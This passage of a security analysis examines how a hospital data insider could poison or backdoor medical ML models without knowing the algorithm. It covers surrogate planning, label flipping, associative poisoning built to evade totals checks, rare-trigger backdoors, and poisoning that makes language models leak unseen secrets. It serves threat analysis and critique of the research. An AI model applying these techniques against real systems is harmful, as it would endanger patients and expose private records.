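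Five of the eight involve an insider who tampers with data. In the attack on the joint pathology model, the attacker manipulates what one hospital's training process sends to the others, which takes more than access to records. The attack on the general medical model happens at the vendor.

The fake patients are outsiders who can only add data. They make appointments over 12 to 18 months and describe invented symptoms, which software transcribes into genuine medical records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this would cost $100 to $400 per person, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total. Someone who already had write access to the notes could create similar entries at almost no cost, but without real appointments to match them.

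Only the organ-allocation and triage scenarios depend on changing old records, which is the administrator's most distinctive power. Both have low confidence ratings, and the paper calls the organ-allocation scenario "extrapolated" and the triage scenario "speculative". The best-supported scenarios describe insiders who add data, so the paper is better evidence about technicians and people who give feedback than about administrators. An administrator could carry out those attacks too, but the paper offers little evidence that editing old records could let them do more damage.

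The detection times are also estimates, based on Abtahi and colleagues' judgement and informed by the laboratory studies. The paper is not entirely consistent about them. Its abstract gives a common range of 6 to 12 months, another passage gives 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass standard testing, and the projections of patient harm assume 12 to 24 months.

There are good reasons to expect long delays, though. If the pneumonia detector failed mostly on one demographic group, doctors might attribute this to health disparities they already knew about. In organ allocation, outcomes take years to appear, and there are only about 40,000 transplants a year in the United States. Suppose tampering lowered one-year survival in one group of patients from 90% to 87%. By a standard rule of thumb for comparing two proportions, an investigator would need about 1,800 patients in each group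 to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 500 patients a year were in the disadvantaged group, reaching that number would take more than three and a half years, plus another year to see who survived. The paper's estimate of three to five years is plausible on these assumptions, but a larger effect would show up much sooner.

Bias can last a long time without an attacker. Abtahi and colleagues cite a race-adjusted formula for estimating kidney function that delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022.

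A check at the insider's own institution has a better chance of finding poisoned records than a check on the pooled data, which weakens one of the paper's arguments about detection. In the paper's example, 50 institutions each contribute 20,000 records, and 250 of the records from one institution are poisoned. These make up 0.025% of the pooled data, which the paper calls "entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection". At the insider's institution they make up 1.25% of the records, a share 50 times as large, though this may still be too small to notice.

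The paper also argues that a hospital cannot avoid the problem by building its own model. The insider has the same access to the data whoever trains the model. In-house development might even make it easier for the administrator to find out which learning algorithm was used, if the people who chose it work nearby.

### Real incidents

In public cases, staff at technology companies have been accused of tampering with training, planting a listening device, copying technology and reading private records. These cases vary widely in how closely they match the data insider.

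ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and later sued him. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company alleges he tampered with an internal model-training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages* also describes the accusation as code tampering and adds that a Beijing court had accepted the case.

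Accounts differ on what the intern attacked. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes an attack on the infrastructure for training a large language model. In a statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said that the intern had interfered with a research project and that its large models were not involved. The company also said that stories about the damage contained "exaggerations and inaccuracies", according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*.

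On either account, this case comes closest to an attack on training. It still doesn't fit the data insider, because the intern allegedly changed code, not data, and his access resembled a machine learning engineer's. The case is better evidence about motive, since a dispute over resources was allegedly enough to make him sabotage a colleague's model.

The 2026 case at OpenAI involved a different kind of access. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), an engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September, about two days after he installed it. He had worked on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. He is charged with intercepting conversations,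 not with changing data or models.

In October, ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reported that prosecutors had not said why the former employee might have wanted the recordings, though they described frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. A judge later granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports.

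If the allegations are true, the engineer was seeking knowledge and relied on physical access to the building. He is a poor match for the data insider, but his case bears on the threat model's assumption that the insider does not know the learning algorithm. The US Department of Justice says that meetings in the room often covered proprietary research and technical progress. A data insider who overheard such meetings might learn what kind of model her records were going to train, so an organisation that relies on her not knowing the algorithm also relies on keeping those conversations private.

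Theft is a more familiar accusation. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the indictment of Linwei Ding on four counts of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. An insider who copies technology learns how a system works but does not alter its training data.

The case of two former Twitter employees is a closer example of an administrator's ability to read data. In the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, prosecutors accused them of obtaining private information from users' accounts and passing it to Saudi officials. The users included dissidents and critics of the government, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, which also notes a jury's verdict on one of the employees in August 2022. The employees went through records their jobs let them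 access, but the case involved no changes to records and no model.

Abtahi and colleagues cite one real precedent for their vendor scenario, the SolarWinds attack. Intruders compromised the company's software build process and so reached thousands of its customers, though they tampered with software rather than training data.

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a data insider poisoning a model. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a hospital that found a few hundred wrong diagnoses in its archive would probably take them for mistakes. But without a confirmed case, nobody can check the estimated detection times against a real attack.

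## Which attacks become realistic with the data but not the model?

The hospital administrator can do more to the archive than any outsider, and some attacks require little beyond that access. Others require seeing the model's outputs or changing a new scan before the model processes it, and her database permissions may not allow either. The table assumes that she can both read and write records in the archive, and that the vendor trains on the records she edits.

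| Attack | What access to the data adds | What not knowing the algorithm removes | What else it takes | Realistic for her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Writing changes what the model learns; reading shows which records to change | Exact calculation of the most damaging edits | Nothing | Yes |
| Backdoor | Writing plants the trigger | Certainty that the trigger survives processing | Control of a new input | Yes, if new scans pass through her hands |
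| Evasion | Reading supplies the data for a surrogate | Direct calculation against the real model | Control of a new input | Only by transfer |
| Membership inference and model inversion | Reading gives the answer directly | Nothing that matters | Nothing | Pointless, except for records she can't read |
| Copying the model | Reading lets her train her own | An exact replica | Computing power and some skill | Yes, as a substitute |
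| Tampering with the training code | Nothing | Knowledge of what to change | Access to the vendor's systems | No |
| Poisoning a model so that it leaks records | Writing creates the leak; reading makes it unnecessary | A well-matched surrogate | Queries to the finished model | Mainly for people who can write but not read |

### Poisoning and backdoors

Access to the data helps the insider most with poisoning, because a false diagnosis in the training set can mislead the model whichever algorithm is used to train it. But without knowing the algorithm, she can't calculate which edits would do the most damage.

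Read access matters here too, because untargeted edits may achieve very little. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) randomly flipped up to 20% of the training labels in a dataset of cyberattacks on a power system. This changed the retrained detectors' scores by an average of at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores had little room to fall, since the best was about 0.6 and random guessing would have scored 0.5. An administrator who can read the archive can instead choose which records to edit, as with the 400 portable scans.

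A backdoor attack is harder for the insider to carry out, because the trigger has to appear on new scans as well as old ones and survive processing that she can't see.

### Evasion with a substitute model

The administrator could try to make the vendor's model misjudge a new scan by training a surrogate on the archive and working out a small change to the scan that fools the surrogate. The attack transfers if the same change also fools the vendor's model.

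A linear model shows why an attack designed on a surrogate can fail against the vendor's model. Suppose the vendor's model multiplies two measurements by weights of 3 and 1 and adds the results to get a score. The most efficient way to lower the score is to reduce the measurements in the ratio 3 to 1, which lowers it by √10 ≈ 3.2 for each unit of overall change. If the surrogate has learned weights of 1 and 3 instead, an attack designed on it lowers the real score by (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/√10 ≈ 1.9, or 60% as much. If the surrogate's weights are −1 and 3, the attack has no effect on the real score, although it lowers the surrogate's score by 3.2 per unit.

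*An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models* (Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar, 2024) is an early power-grid study that compares the same attacker with the true model and with a substitute. The researchers simulated 1,500 events on a synthetic South Carolina grid with 95 sensors. Half the events were the loss of a generator, and the other half were the loss of a large consumer of power. To tell the two apart, they tried logistic regression, which is a linear model, and gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

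Their attacker could see every sensor's readings and knew how the operator turned them into features, but could alter at most 20 of the sensors. The attacker shifted an event's features until a classifier gave the wrong answer, converted them back into sensor readings, and repeated the process if the classifier then classified the altered readings correctly. The classifier used for this was the operator's own in the white-box test and, in the grey-box test, one of the other type trained on different historical events from the same grid.

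When the attacker had the true classifier, altering two or three sensors brought the AUC close to 0. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks two events, one of each kind, in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and a value near 0 means it ranks almost every pair backwards. When the attacker used the substitute, the AUC fell by an amount that Bahwal and colleagues call "relatively modest" in their conclusion, though elsewhere they describe the loss of accuracy as significant. Gradient boosting held up better than logistic regression. Controlling more sensors did not reliably help the attacker against logistic regression, probably because an attack designed for the other model may be "pushing in the wrong direction".

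This study can't show how much not knowing the algorithm weakened the attack. The substitute differed from the true classifier in both its type and its 600 training events, and either difference could explain the weaker attack. The attacker also guessed the wrong type of classifier every time, while a hospital administrator has the real training data and might guess the type correctly.

A 2026 experiment comes closer to her position. Islam and Shihavuddin gave their attacker the detectors' own training data and the same data preparation, and withheld only the model. An attack designed on a surrogate, a small neural network, left a logistic regression detector with 84% of its original score, while an attack of the same maximum size designed on the detector itself left 21%. These were the weak detectors from the label-flipping test, so both percentages are relative to an original score barely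 better than chance.

They also attacked detectors on two simulated grids, the best of which were almost perfect detectors. A standard check for bad data flagged every altered record that violated the physics of power flow, so a realistic attack had to obey the physics. Attacks that did so cut the score of a neural network known to the attacker from at least 0.98 to 0.30. But at the largest size tested, they stopped transferring from surrogates like the neural network to detectors built from decision trees. On the larger grid, an attack designed on one tree-based model transferred to others. An insider who can guess the general family of the vendor's model may therefore have a large advantage over one who can't.

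Putting more effort into fooling the surrogate does not necessarily help. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found that an attack that took a single step against the surrogate transferred far better to a malware detector made of decision trees than one that took many steps. Perhaps the longer attack exploits peculiarities that only the surrogate has.

An insider who can read the model's past answers can also train the surrogate to imitate them. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who damages power lines and wants to hide which ones. The attacker has local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs, but never queries the detector and doesn't know its design. The attacker could alter at most nine measurements, each by no more than 25%. The table gives the detector's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed lines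 and false alarms.

| | Grid with 30 connection points | Grid with 118 connection points |
|---|---|---|
| No false data | 0.774 | 0.749 |
| Random alterations | 0.720 | 0.714 |
| Attack designed on the surrogate | 0.517 | 0.627 |
| Better of two attacks that query the detector | 0.535 | 0.656 |

When the attacker could alter 12 or 15 measurements, the attacks with live queries did better on the smaller grid, but not on the larger one. Ren and colleagues did not test an attacker without the past outputs, so it isn't clear how much the record helped. They suggest encrypting the detector's confidence scores or making them less precise. At the hospital, the equivalent record would be a table of the vendor's past predictions, which an administrator might be able to read even if she cannot submit her own scans.

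All these attackers could alter the measurements sent to a working model, but permission to edit an archive does not give the administrator that ability. She can attempt evasion only if new scans pass through a system she controls, and she may then have simpler ways to cause harm, such as swapping two patients' scans.

### Privacy attacks on records she can already read

An administrator who can look up a patient in the data has little use for membership inference, unless the vendor combined her hospital's archive with records from other hospitals. She can't read those records, so she would have to infer whether a patient's record is among them. Wu and Cao describe an attack that observes how a model's answers change when the attacker slightly rewords a text. The attacker trains a neural network to distinguish members of the training set from other records, which requires some known members.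 The administrator's own archive gives her thousands, although her version of the attack would have to work on images. She would also need to query the vendor's model, and access to the archive doesn't allow that.

Model inversion uses a model's answers to infer the data behind them. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* describes how researchers inferred a patient's genetic marker from a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. An administrator who can open the patient's file doesn't need this attack unless another department keeps the marker in a table she can't read. Inversion also tends to produce an average example of a class, such as a typical scan with pneumonia, rather than any one patient's record.

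### Copying the model or changing its code

An outsider who wants to copy a model can send it many inputs and train an imitation on the answers. The administrator doesn't need to query the model, because she has the scans and the radiologists' diagnoses and can train her own. If the vendor's product is valuable because of the archive, she has taken most of that value, but her model may be much worse if the vendor's advantage comes from its methods or from other hospitals' data.

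Even a good substitute model could perform as well as the vendor's without making the same errors. If each classifies 95% of scans correctly, they must agree on at least 90%, but they may get entirely different scans wrong. A buyer of the substitute might not care, but the difference matters a lot to someone planning an evasion attack, who needs to know where the vendor's model fails.

She cannot tamper with the training code. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* calls this "logic corruption" and ranks it as the most advanced attack on training, well above reading or editing the data. It requires knowledge of the algorithm and access to the vendor's systems. She might conceivably get in with a file that exploits a bug in the vendor's software, but she would then be an ordinary intruder rather than a data insider.

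### Writing without reading

Many insiders can read the data or write to it, but not both. A researcher with a read-only copy of the archive can train a surrogate or rival model and leak patients' records directly, but can't poison the data. A clinic that contributes to a shared archive may be able to add records without seeing anyone else's.

Someone who can only add records can threaten other people's privacy as well as the model's accuracy. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can poison a language model so that it reveals records the attacker has never seen.

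Suppose the training data contain a sentence that gives Alice's social security number. The attacker knows the form of the sentence but not the number. They add sentences of the same form with random numbers, designed so that training makes the model less likely to produce those numbers. Training on the genuine sentence makes the model more likely to produce the true number. The finished model is then much more likely to produce the true number than any similar one, and the attacker obtains it by prompting the model to complete the sentence.

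The title refers to the model's loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a text. The attack raises the loss around the secret and leaves a narrow dip at the secret itself. In a test with one social security number, adding poisoned records raised the probability that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, gave to the true number from 0.003 to 0.44, so its loss on the number fell from 5.8 to 0.8.

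Al Mamun and colleagues considered three attackers who do not see the secret but know the format of the record and can query the finished model. For each of nine language models, the table shows how many of 100 secrets the model would produce with a probability above 0.5. At that level, an attacker who queries the model twice has a better than 75% chance of getting the secret.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Secrets exposed without the attack | Secrets exposed with it |
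|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model poisoning | Added records and the quantity that training minimises | 0–1 | 99–100 |
| Data poisoning | Added records only | 0–1 | 54–100 |
| Federated learning | The local training of one of ten participants who build a model together | 0–7 | 83–100 |

The data poisoner is the attacker who resembles an insider with write access. This attacker extracted at least 98 of the 100 secrets from each of the three Llama models, and between 54 and 76 from each of the six smaller models. Scores on standard ability tests barely changed, so a vendor who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect an attack.

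The attack needs many poisoned records, though. In the single-secret test, about 100 worked best, while 50 had little effect and 500 or more weakened the attack. For models that handle both images and text, the researchers used 10,000 poisoned records in a set of 200,000 to target 100 secrets, a poisoning rate of about 5%. That is roughly 200 times the rate in Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical attack on a pneumonia detector.

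The attack also requires some knowledge of the learner. The attacker designs the decoys on a surrogate with the same architecture as the target, and Al Mamun and colleagues do not report what happens when the architectures differ. Their results therefore apply best to someone who can add records and knows what kind of model will learn from them. An insider who has to guess the architecture might do worse, and one who can read the archive would not need the attack. Still, an organisation that stops a contractor from reading records but lets them keep adding new ones can't assume that the records are safe.

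The paper also claims to get around differential privacy, a training method that adds noise and limits how much any single record can influence the model. A number called ε measures the limit. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and an infinite ε gives none. In tests on GPT-2 Small with the direct version of the attack, differential privacy stopped the model from producing the secret. The researchers then compared the model's loss on many candidate numbers and looked for the narrow dip. This ranked the true number first only when they had reduced the noise so far that ε was infinite. With ε at 10 or 100, it ranked in the top 100 candidates but not the top 50.

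## How can someone poison a model without knowing how it learns?

An administrator who wants to do the most damage with the fewest edits must predict what the vendor's model will learn from the altered archive. That depends on the learning algorithm, which she doesn't know. She can guess an algorithm and plan her edits against it, or look for edits that should harm almost any model.

### A problem inside a problem

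Researchers usually write poisoning as two nested problems. The inner problem belongs to the vendor, whose training finds the parameters w* that minimise the loss on the altered data, D′. The outer problem belongs to the attacker, who chooses D′ so that the resulting model does badly on V, a set of correctly labelled examples held out of training:

maximise over D′:  Σ ℓ( f(x; w*), y ), summed over the examples in V

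where w* minimises over w:  Σ ℓ( f(x; w), y ), summed over the examples in D′

The attacker can choose only a D′ within her reach, for example one with at most 200 flipped labels.

The learning algorithm f appears in both lines. It determines which parameters the altered data lead to in the second line and which errors those parameters cause in the first, so an attacker who doesn't know f can't calculate either sum.

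The same formula covers different goals. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) distinguishes them by the examples on which the attacker measures error. If V represents ordinary cases, the attack lowers accuracy in general. If V contains only pneumonia scans from the portable machine, the attack targets those scans. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer can instead minimise the loss for that answer, as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes.

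Even an attacker who knows f can rarely solve the problem exactly. There are about 10¹¹⁹ ways to choose 200 of the 400 portable scans, and testing each choice would mean training a model. Attackers therefore tend to start with a rough choice and improve it. Cinà and colleagues describe an early attack on support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest gap between classes. The attack calculated how a small change to a poisoned record would affect the trained model's error, changed the record in the direction that raised the error, and repeated this until the error stopped rising. Such calculations require a lot of computation, and *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives this as the reason attacks based on rules of thumb have become appealing.

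Many algorithms have hyperparameters that the vendor can retune after collecting new data, and the formula also leaves this out. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) argues that ignoring this retuning leads to overestimating the attacker's influence, because the new settings may dampen the effect of the poisoned records.

### One flipped label, four learners

A small example shows how much depends on f. Suppose each training record is a single number. Class A has records at 1, 2 and 3, and class B has records at 7, 8 and 9. The attacker changes the label of the record at 9 from B to A.

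A nearest-mean learner stores the average of each class and gives a new point the label of the closer average. Before the edit, the averages are 2 and 8, so the boundary is at 5. After the edit, class A averages (1 + 2 + 3 + 9)/4 = 3.75 and class B averages 7.5, so the boundary moves to 5.625. A new point at 5.3 changes from B to A, while one at 8.8 is still B.

A one-nearest-neighbour learner gives each new point the label of the closest training record. The point at 5.3 is closest to 7, so it remains B. The point at 8.8 is closest to 9, so it becomes A, which means the same edit causes an error at the opposite end of class B.

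If the vendor uses three neighbours instead of one and takes a majority vote, the records at 7 and 8 outvote the false label and nothing changes. Gaussian naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each class and picks the class whose curve, weighted by the number of records, is higher at the new point. The false label raises the standard deviation of class A's curve from 0.8 to 3.1 and lowers class B's from 0.8 to 0.5, so the model now picks class B only in a narrow band around 7.5.

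| Learner | Where it predicts B before the edit | Where it predicts B after the edit | Point at 5.3 | Point at 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mean | Above 5 | Above 5.625 | Changes to A | Stays B |
| One nearest neighbour | Above 5 | Between 5 and 8.5 | Stays B | Changes to A |
| Three nearest neighbours | Above 5 | Above 5 | Stays B | Stays B |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | Above 5 | Between 6.6 and 8.6 | Changes to A | Changes to A |

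The four learners made identical predictions before the edit, so an attacker who tested the vendor's model on ordinary cases could not have told them apart. Yet after one false label, the four learners produced every possible combination of errors on these two points.

### Planning with a surrogate

An attacker who doesn't know f can substitute a guess. Muñoz-González and colleagues write the nested problem for this attacker by splitting the available data in two. The attacker trains a surrogate model on one part plus the poisoned records, then measures the surrogate's errors on the other part. The hospital administrator can use the real archive for both parts.

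The attacker's guess at the algorithm affects which record she should change. Suppose she may flip one label in class B and wants the model to misclassify three held-out points at 5.8, 8.7 and 8.9, all of which belong to B. She has only three possible edits, so she can easily try them all.

| Record whose label the attacker flips | Errors if the victim uses nearest mean | Errors if the victim uses one nearest neighbour |
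|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 |

An attacker with a nearest-neighbour surrogate would flip 9, which causes two errors if the guess is right and none if the victim uses nearest mean. An attacker with a nearest-mean surrogate would flip 7, which causes one error either way. Someone with no idea which algorithm is in use might also prefer 7, since it does some harm in both cases. On a larger scale, the administrator can train several surrogates and look for edits that hurt all of them.

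*The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) questions whether attackers need to solve the nested problem at all to poison linear classifiers. It also notes an earlier finding that poisoned data can do serious damage when the surrogate and the victim are of similar complexity. Measuring how much damage remains when the attacker guesses the wrong algorithm requires experiments on real data.

### The outlier-oriented attack

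*Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2024) describes a grey-box attacker whose position resembles the administrator's. The attacker knows the dataset but not the configuration of the victim's model, and changes only labels. The attacker trains a surrogate model, finds the training records farthest from its decision boundary, and gives them the wrong class.

The researchers built surrogates from six families of algorithm: support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, nearest neighbours, Gaussian naive Bayes and neural networks. (A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.) They had to define "distance" differently for each family. For example, a support vector machine gives every record a score that grows with the record's distance from the boundary, but a decision tree has no such score, so they used the record's depth in the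 tree.

They changed between 5% and 25% of the labels in three datasets. Iris contains four measurements of flowers from three species. MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The third dataset came from ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion images, and had 603 records in four classes.

The main results are for the Iris dataset with 15% of the labels changed. The published version, *Outlier-oriented poisoning attack* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2025), gives the same figures.

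| Algorithm | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 56.07 |
| Nearest neighbours | 22.81 |
| Random forest | 17.52 |
| Decision tree | 12.28 |

The small example suggests why naive Bayes did so badly. A mislabelled record far from the boundary widens the bell curve of the class it is added to, which can change predictions for records far from it. A decision tree can often limit the damage by adding a branch around the false labels. Paracha and colleagues attribute random forests' relative resilience to averaging over many trees.

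The falls were smaller on the other datasets. With 25% of labels changed, decision trees lost 31.6 points on Iris, 15.18 on MNIST and 17.88 on ISIC. Paracha and colleagues conclude that having more classes reduces the damage. But the three datasets also differ in size, noise and number of features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

These are high poisoning rates. In the hospital's archive of 100,000 scans, 15% would be 15,000 false diagnoses. An administrator could write them with a single command, but they would be much easier to notice than a few hundred edits to one group of patients.

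### Checking the evidence

The most important limitation is that the surrogates come from the same algorithm families as the victims. The paper says that the attacker knows only the datasets. Paracha's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, includes the same experiments but is less consistent about this. Its section on the attacker's knowledge says that "only the dataset and algorithm family are known", while a later passage mentions only the datasets. In a case study on skin cancer, the surrogate uses the target's algorithm with different settings.

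The paper reports no test in which labels chosen using one type of algorithm, such as a decision tree, were used to poison another, such as a neural network. Its results therefore apply to an insider who has found out or correctly guessed the family of algorithm, and don't show what happens when the guess is wrong.

The paper also treats comparing its attack with others as out of scope. Without a test of random label changes at the same rate on the same data, it isn't clear how much the surrogate contributed. In the small example, flipping the farthest record in class B moved the nearest-mean boundary the least, to 5.625. Flipping the record at 8 moved it to 5.75, and flipping the record at 7 moved it to 5.875.

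It is also unclear whether the test labels were clean. The outer problem measures error on correctly labelled examples, and according to the paper, the researchers tested on a "cleaned" 25% of each dataset. A diagram in the thesis also shows a clean test set. But the pseudocode in both documents changes the labels before splitting the data, which would put false labels in the test set too.

The difference could account for some of the results. Suppose a model scores 95% and the attack does not affect it. If 15% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy still falls to about 81%, a drop of 14 points. The reported falls for decision trees and random forests, 12.28 and 17.52 points, are close to this. False test labels alone cannot explain the larger falls for nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. The diagram and the description may well be right and the pseudocode carelessly written,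 but only the original code could confirm this.

Iris is also very small, with 150 records, although the paper lists 170. The four headline falls in accuracy are close to 32/57, 13/57, 10/57 and 7/57, which suggests a test set of about 57 flowers. If so, the results for random forests and decision trees differ by three flowers, and another random split could easily reverse their order. Naive Bayes also lost less accuracy with more poison. At the 25% rate, its accuracy fell about 37 points, from 92.98% to 56.14%, compared with 56 points at a lower rate.

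A separate table in the paper gives results for different numbers of neighbours. With five, the number used in the surrogate, accuracy on Iris at the 15% rate fell from 97.50% to 92.10%, a drop of 5.40 points compared with the headline 22.81. Most accuracies in this table are multiples of 1/38, which fits a test set of 38 flowers, about a quarter of the 150 in Iris, so the two sets of results probably come from different test splits.

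The thesis also appears to contain copying errors. Twelve of its sixteen accuracies for nearest neighbours on MNIST match, digit for digit and in the same positions, its figures for a different attack on a dataset of network traffic, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

The case study on skin cancer has similar problems. Paracha attacked classifiers that had been trained on deliberately altered examples to make them more robust, a method called adversarial training. The thesis reports that changing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 36% for a support vector machine, from 80% to 58.2% for a random forest and from 72% to 70.1% for a neural network. However, its breakdown of errors lists 55 mistakes by the poisoned support vector machine on 151 test images, so 36% is the error rate and the accuracy is 64%. The breakdown also contains an error, because it lists 25 mistakes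 on only 24 malignant images.

The clean models were also poor. Of the 151 test images, 115 were benign, so a program that called every image benign would have been 76% accurate. The clean support vector machine and neural network both missed all 24 malignant images. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether poisoning would make a working diagnostic tool miss cancers.

Together, these problems leave the exact percentages and the ranking of algorithms in doubt. We can be much more confident in the broader finding that changing labels can badly damage some simple classifiers when the attacker knows roughly what kind they are.

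### Edits that need no surrogate

The simplest alternative is to flip labels at random, which requires no knowledge of the algorithm. In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues did this to four datasets of malicious software and network traffic. When they flipped 15% of the labels in one of them, UNSW-NB15, decision trees lost 15.04 points of accuracy and random forests lost 8.5.

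Decision trees were among the most resilient algorithms against the outlier-oriented attack, but random label flipping harmed them badly. The datasets differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. A plausible explanation is that a fully grown tree reproduces nearly every training label, so if 15% of the labels are flipped at random, the tree should be wrong on roughly 15% of new cases. A random forest averages out many of these local mistakes.

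Majority votes have a similar effect. If a quarter of all labels are wrong at random, a vote among three neighbours is wrong about 16% of the time, and a vote among fifteen is wrong less than 2% of the time. In the thesis, random flipping at that rate cut the accuracy of a three-neighbour classifier on CIC-IDS-2017, another dataset of network traffic, from 99.61% to 73.49%. The accuracy of a fifteen-neighbour classifier fell only from 99.42% to 90.43%.

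A majority vote offers much less protection against concentrated edits. If the administrator relabels every portable scan in the archive, all fifteen nearest neighbours of a new portable scan may carry the false label.

In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) developed a more selective attack without a surrogate. It targets generative models, which learn to produce new examples similar to their training data. Their attacker knows the dataset but not the model or how its owner trains it, which is almost exactly the data insider's position. They mention insider access as one way of reaching the data.

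The attack changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. Suppose an attacker swaps some photographs of men without high cheekbones for photographs of women without them, and swaps the same number of photographs of women with high cheekbones for photographs of men with them. The total numbers of men and of people with high cheekbones stay the same, but the two features now occur together more often.

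A similar change could go unnoticed in the hospital's archive. If the administrator relabelled 300 portable scans from pneumonia to healthy and 300 scans from other machines from healthy to pneumonia, the total number of pneumonia cases would stay the same. Someone checking only the totals would miss the edit, but comparing pneumonia rates by machine would reveal it.

Mohus and colleagues trained image generators of two designs on poisoned photographs of celebrities. They trained ten models for each configuration to allow for chance. The table shows the correlation between each pair of features in the generated images, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

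| Features | Generator | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| Open mouth and lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| High cheekbones and male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |

The attack worked on both generators, although the edits were not specific to either. The strength of the effect depended on the learner. Calculated from the proportions that Mohus and colleagues report, the correlation between high cheekbones and being male in the poisoned training data was about 0.94. One generator reproduced less than half of that correlation, and the other reproduced about a sixth.

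This experiment also replaced 58% of the training images, far more than an insider could expect to change unnoticed. In a separate test with one generator, the effect became statistically significant once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data. Results for continuous features, such as the average amount of red in an image, were mixed. Mohus and colleagues suggest that the method could also mislead classifiers, for example by associating a diagnosis with one gender, but they did not test this.

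### Why backdoors depend less on the learner

False labels on ordinary records conflict with correct labels on similar records, and algorithms differ in how they handle the conflict. A backdoor largely avoids this problem by using a distinctive mark that appears only on records with the attacker's chosen label. A learner flexible enough to detect the mark is likely to associate it with that label.

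Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, make this argument precise. Their attacker can manipulate only the training data and has no access to the victim's architecture or training procedure. They assume the victim trains the model well enough that its predictions are close to the best possible for the data it receives. The calculation then does not depend on the details of f.

Let ρ be the poisoning rate. Let p(x) be how common an input x is among clean records, and q(x) how common it is among records with the trigger. If a clean input like x would never belong to the attacker's chosen class, the best estimate of the probability that x belongs to it, given the poisoned data, is

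ρ q(x) / [ (1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x) ]

If the attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the records and x is equally common among clean and triggered records, the estimate is only 0.5%, so the model predicts the correct label. The estimate rises to 50% if x is 199 times as common among triggered records, and to 98% if it is 10,000 times as common. A backdoor can therefore work at a poisoning rate far below the 15% in the outlier-oriented experiments, as long as its trigger is rare in clean data.

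The density-aware sample-specific attack (DSA) applies this idea by giving each image a slightly different, faint pattern, designed so that the altered image falls where clean images are scarce. The attack also solves two nested problems, but the inner one estimates how rare the altered images are instead of simulating the victim's training.

Wang and colleagues compared it with older attacks, including BadNets, which stamps the same patch on every poisoned image and needs no surrogate. The table shows how often a trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned and the victim had no defence.

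| Dataset | Victim | DSA | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Small convolutional network | 100% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects and animals | ResNet-18 | 97.8% | 100% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object | Swin-L | 98.4% | 99.8% |

The CIFAR-10 model still classified 91.1% of clean images correctly after the DSA attack. Crude patches did about as well as optimised patterns. An administrator who knew nothing about the vendor's network might therefore succeed with a simple trigger, if it survived the vendor's processing.

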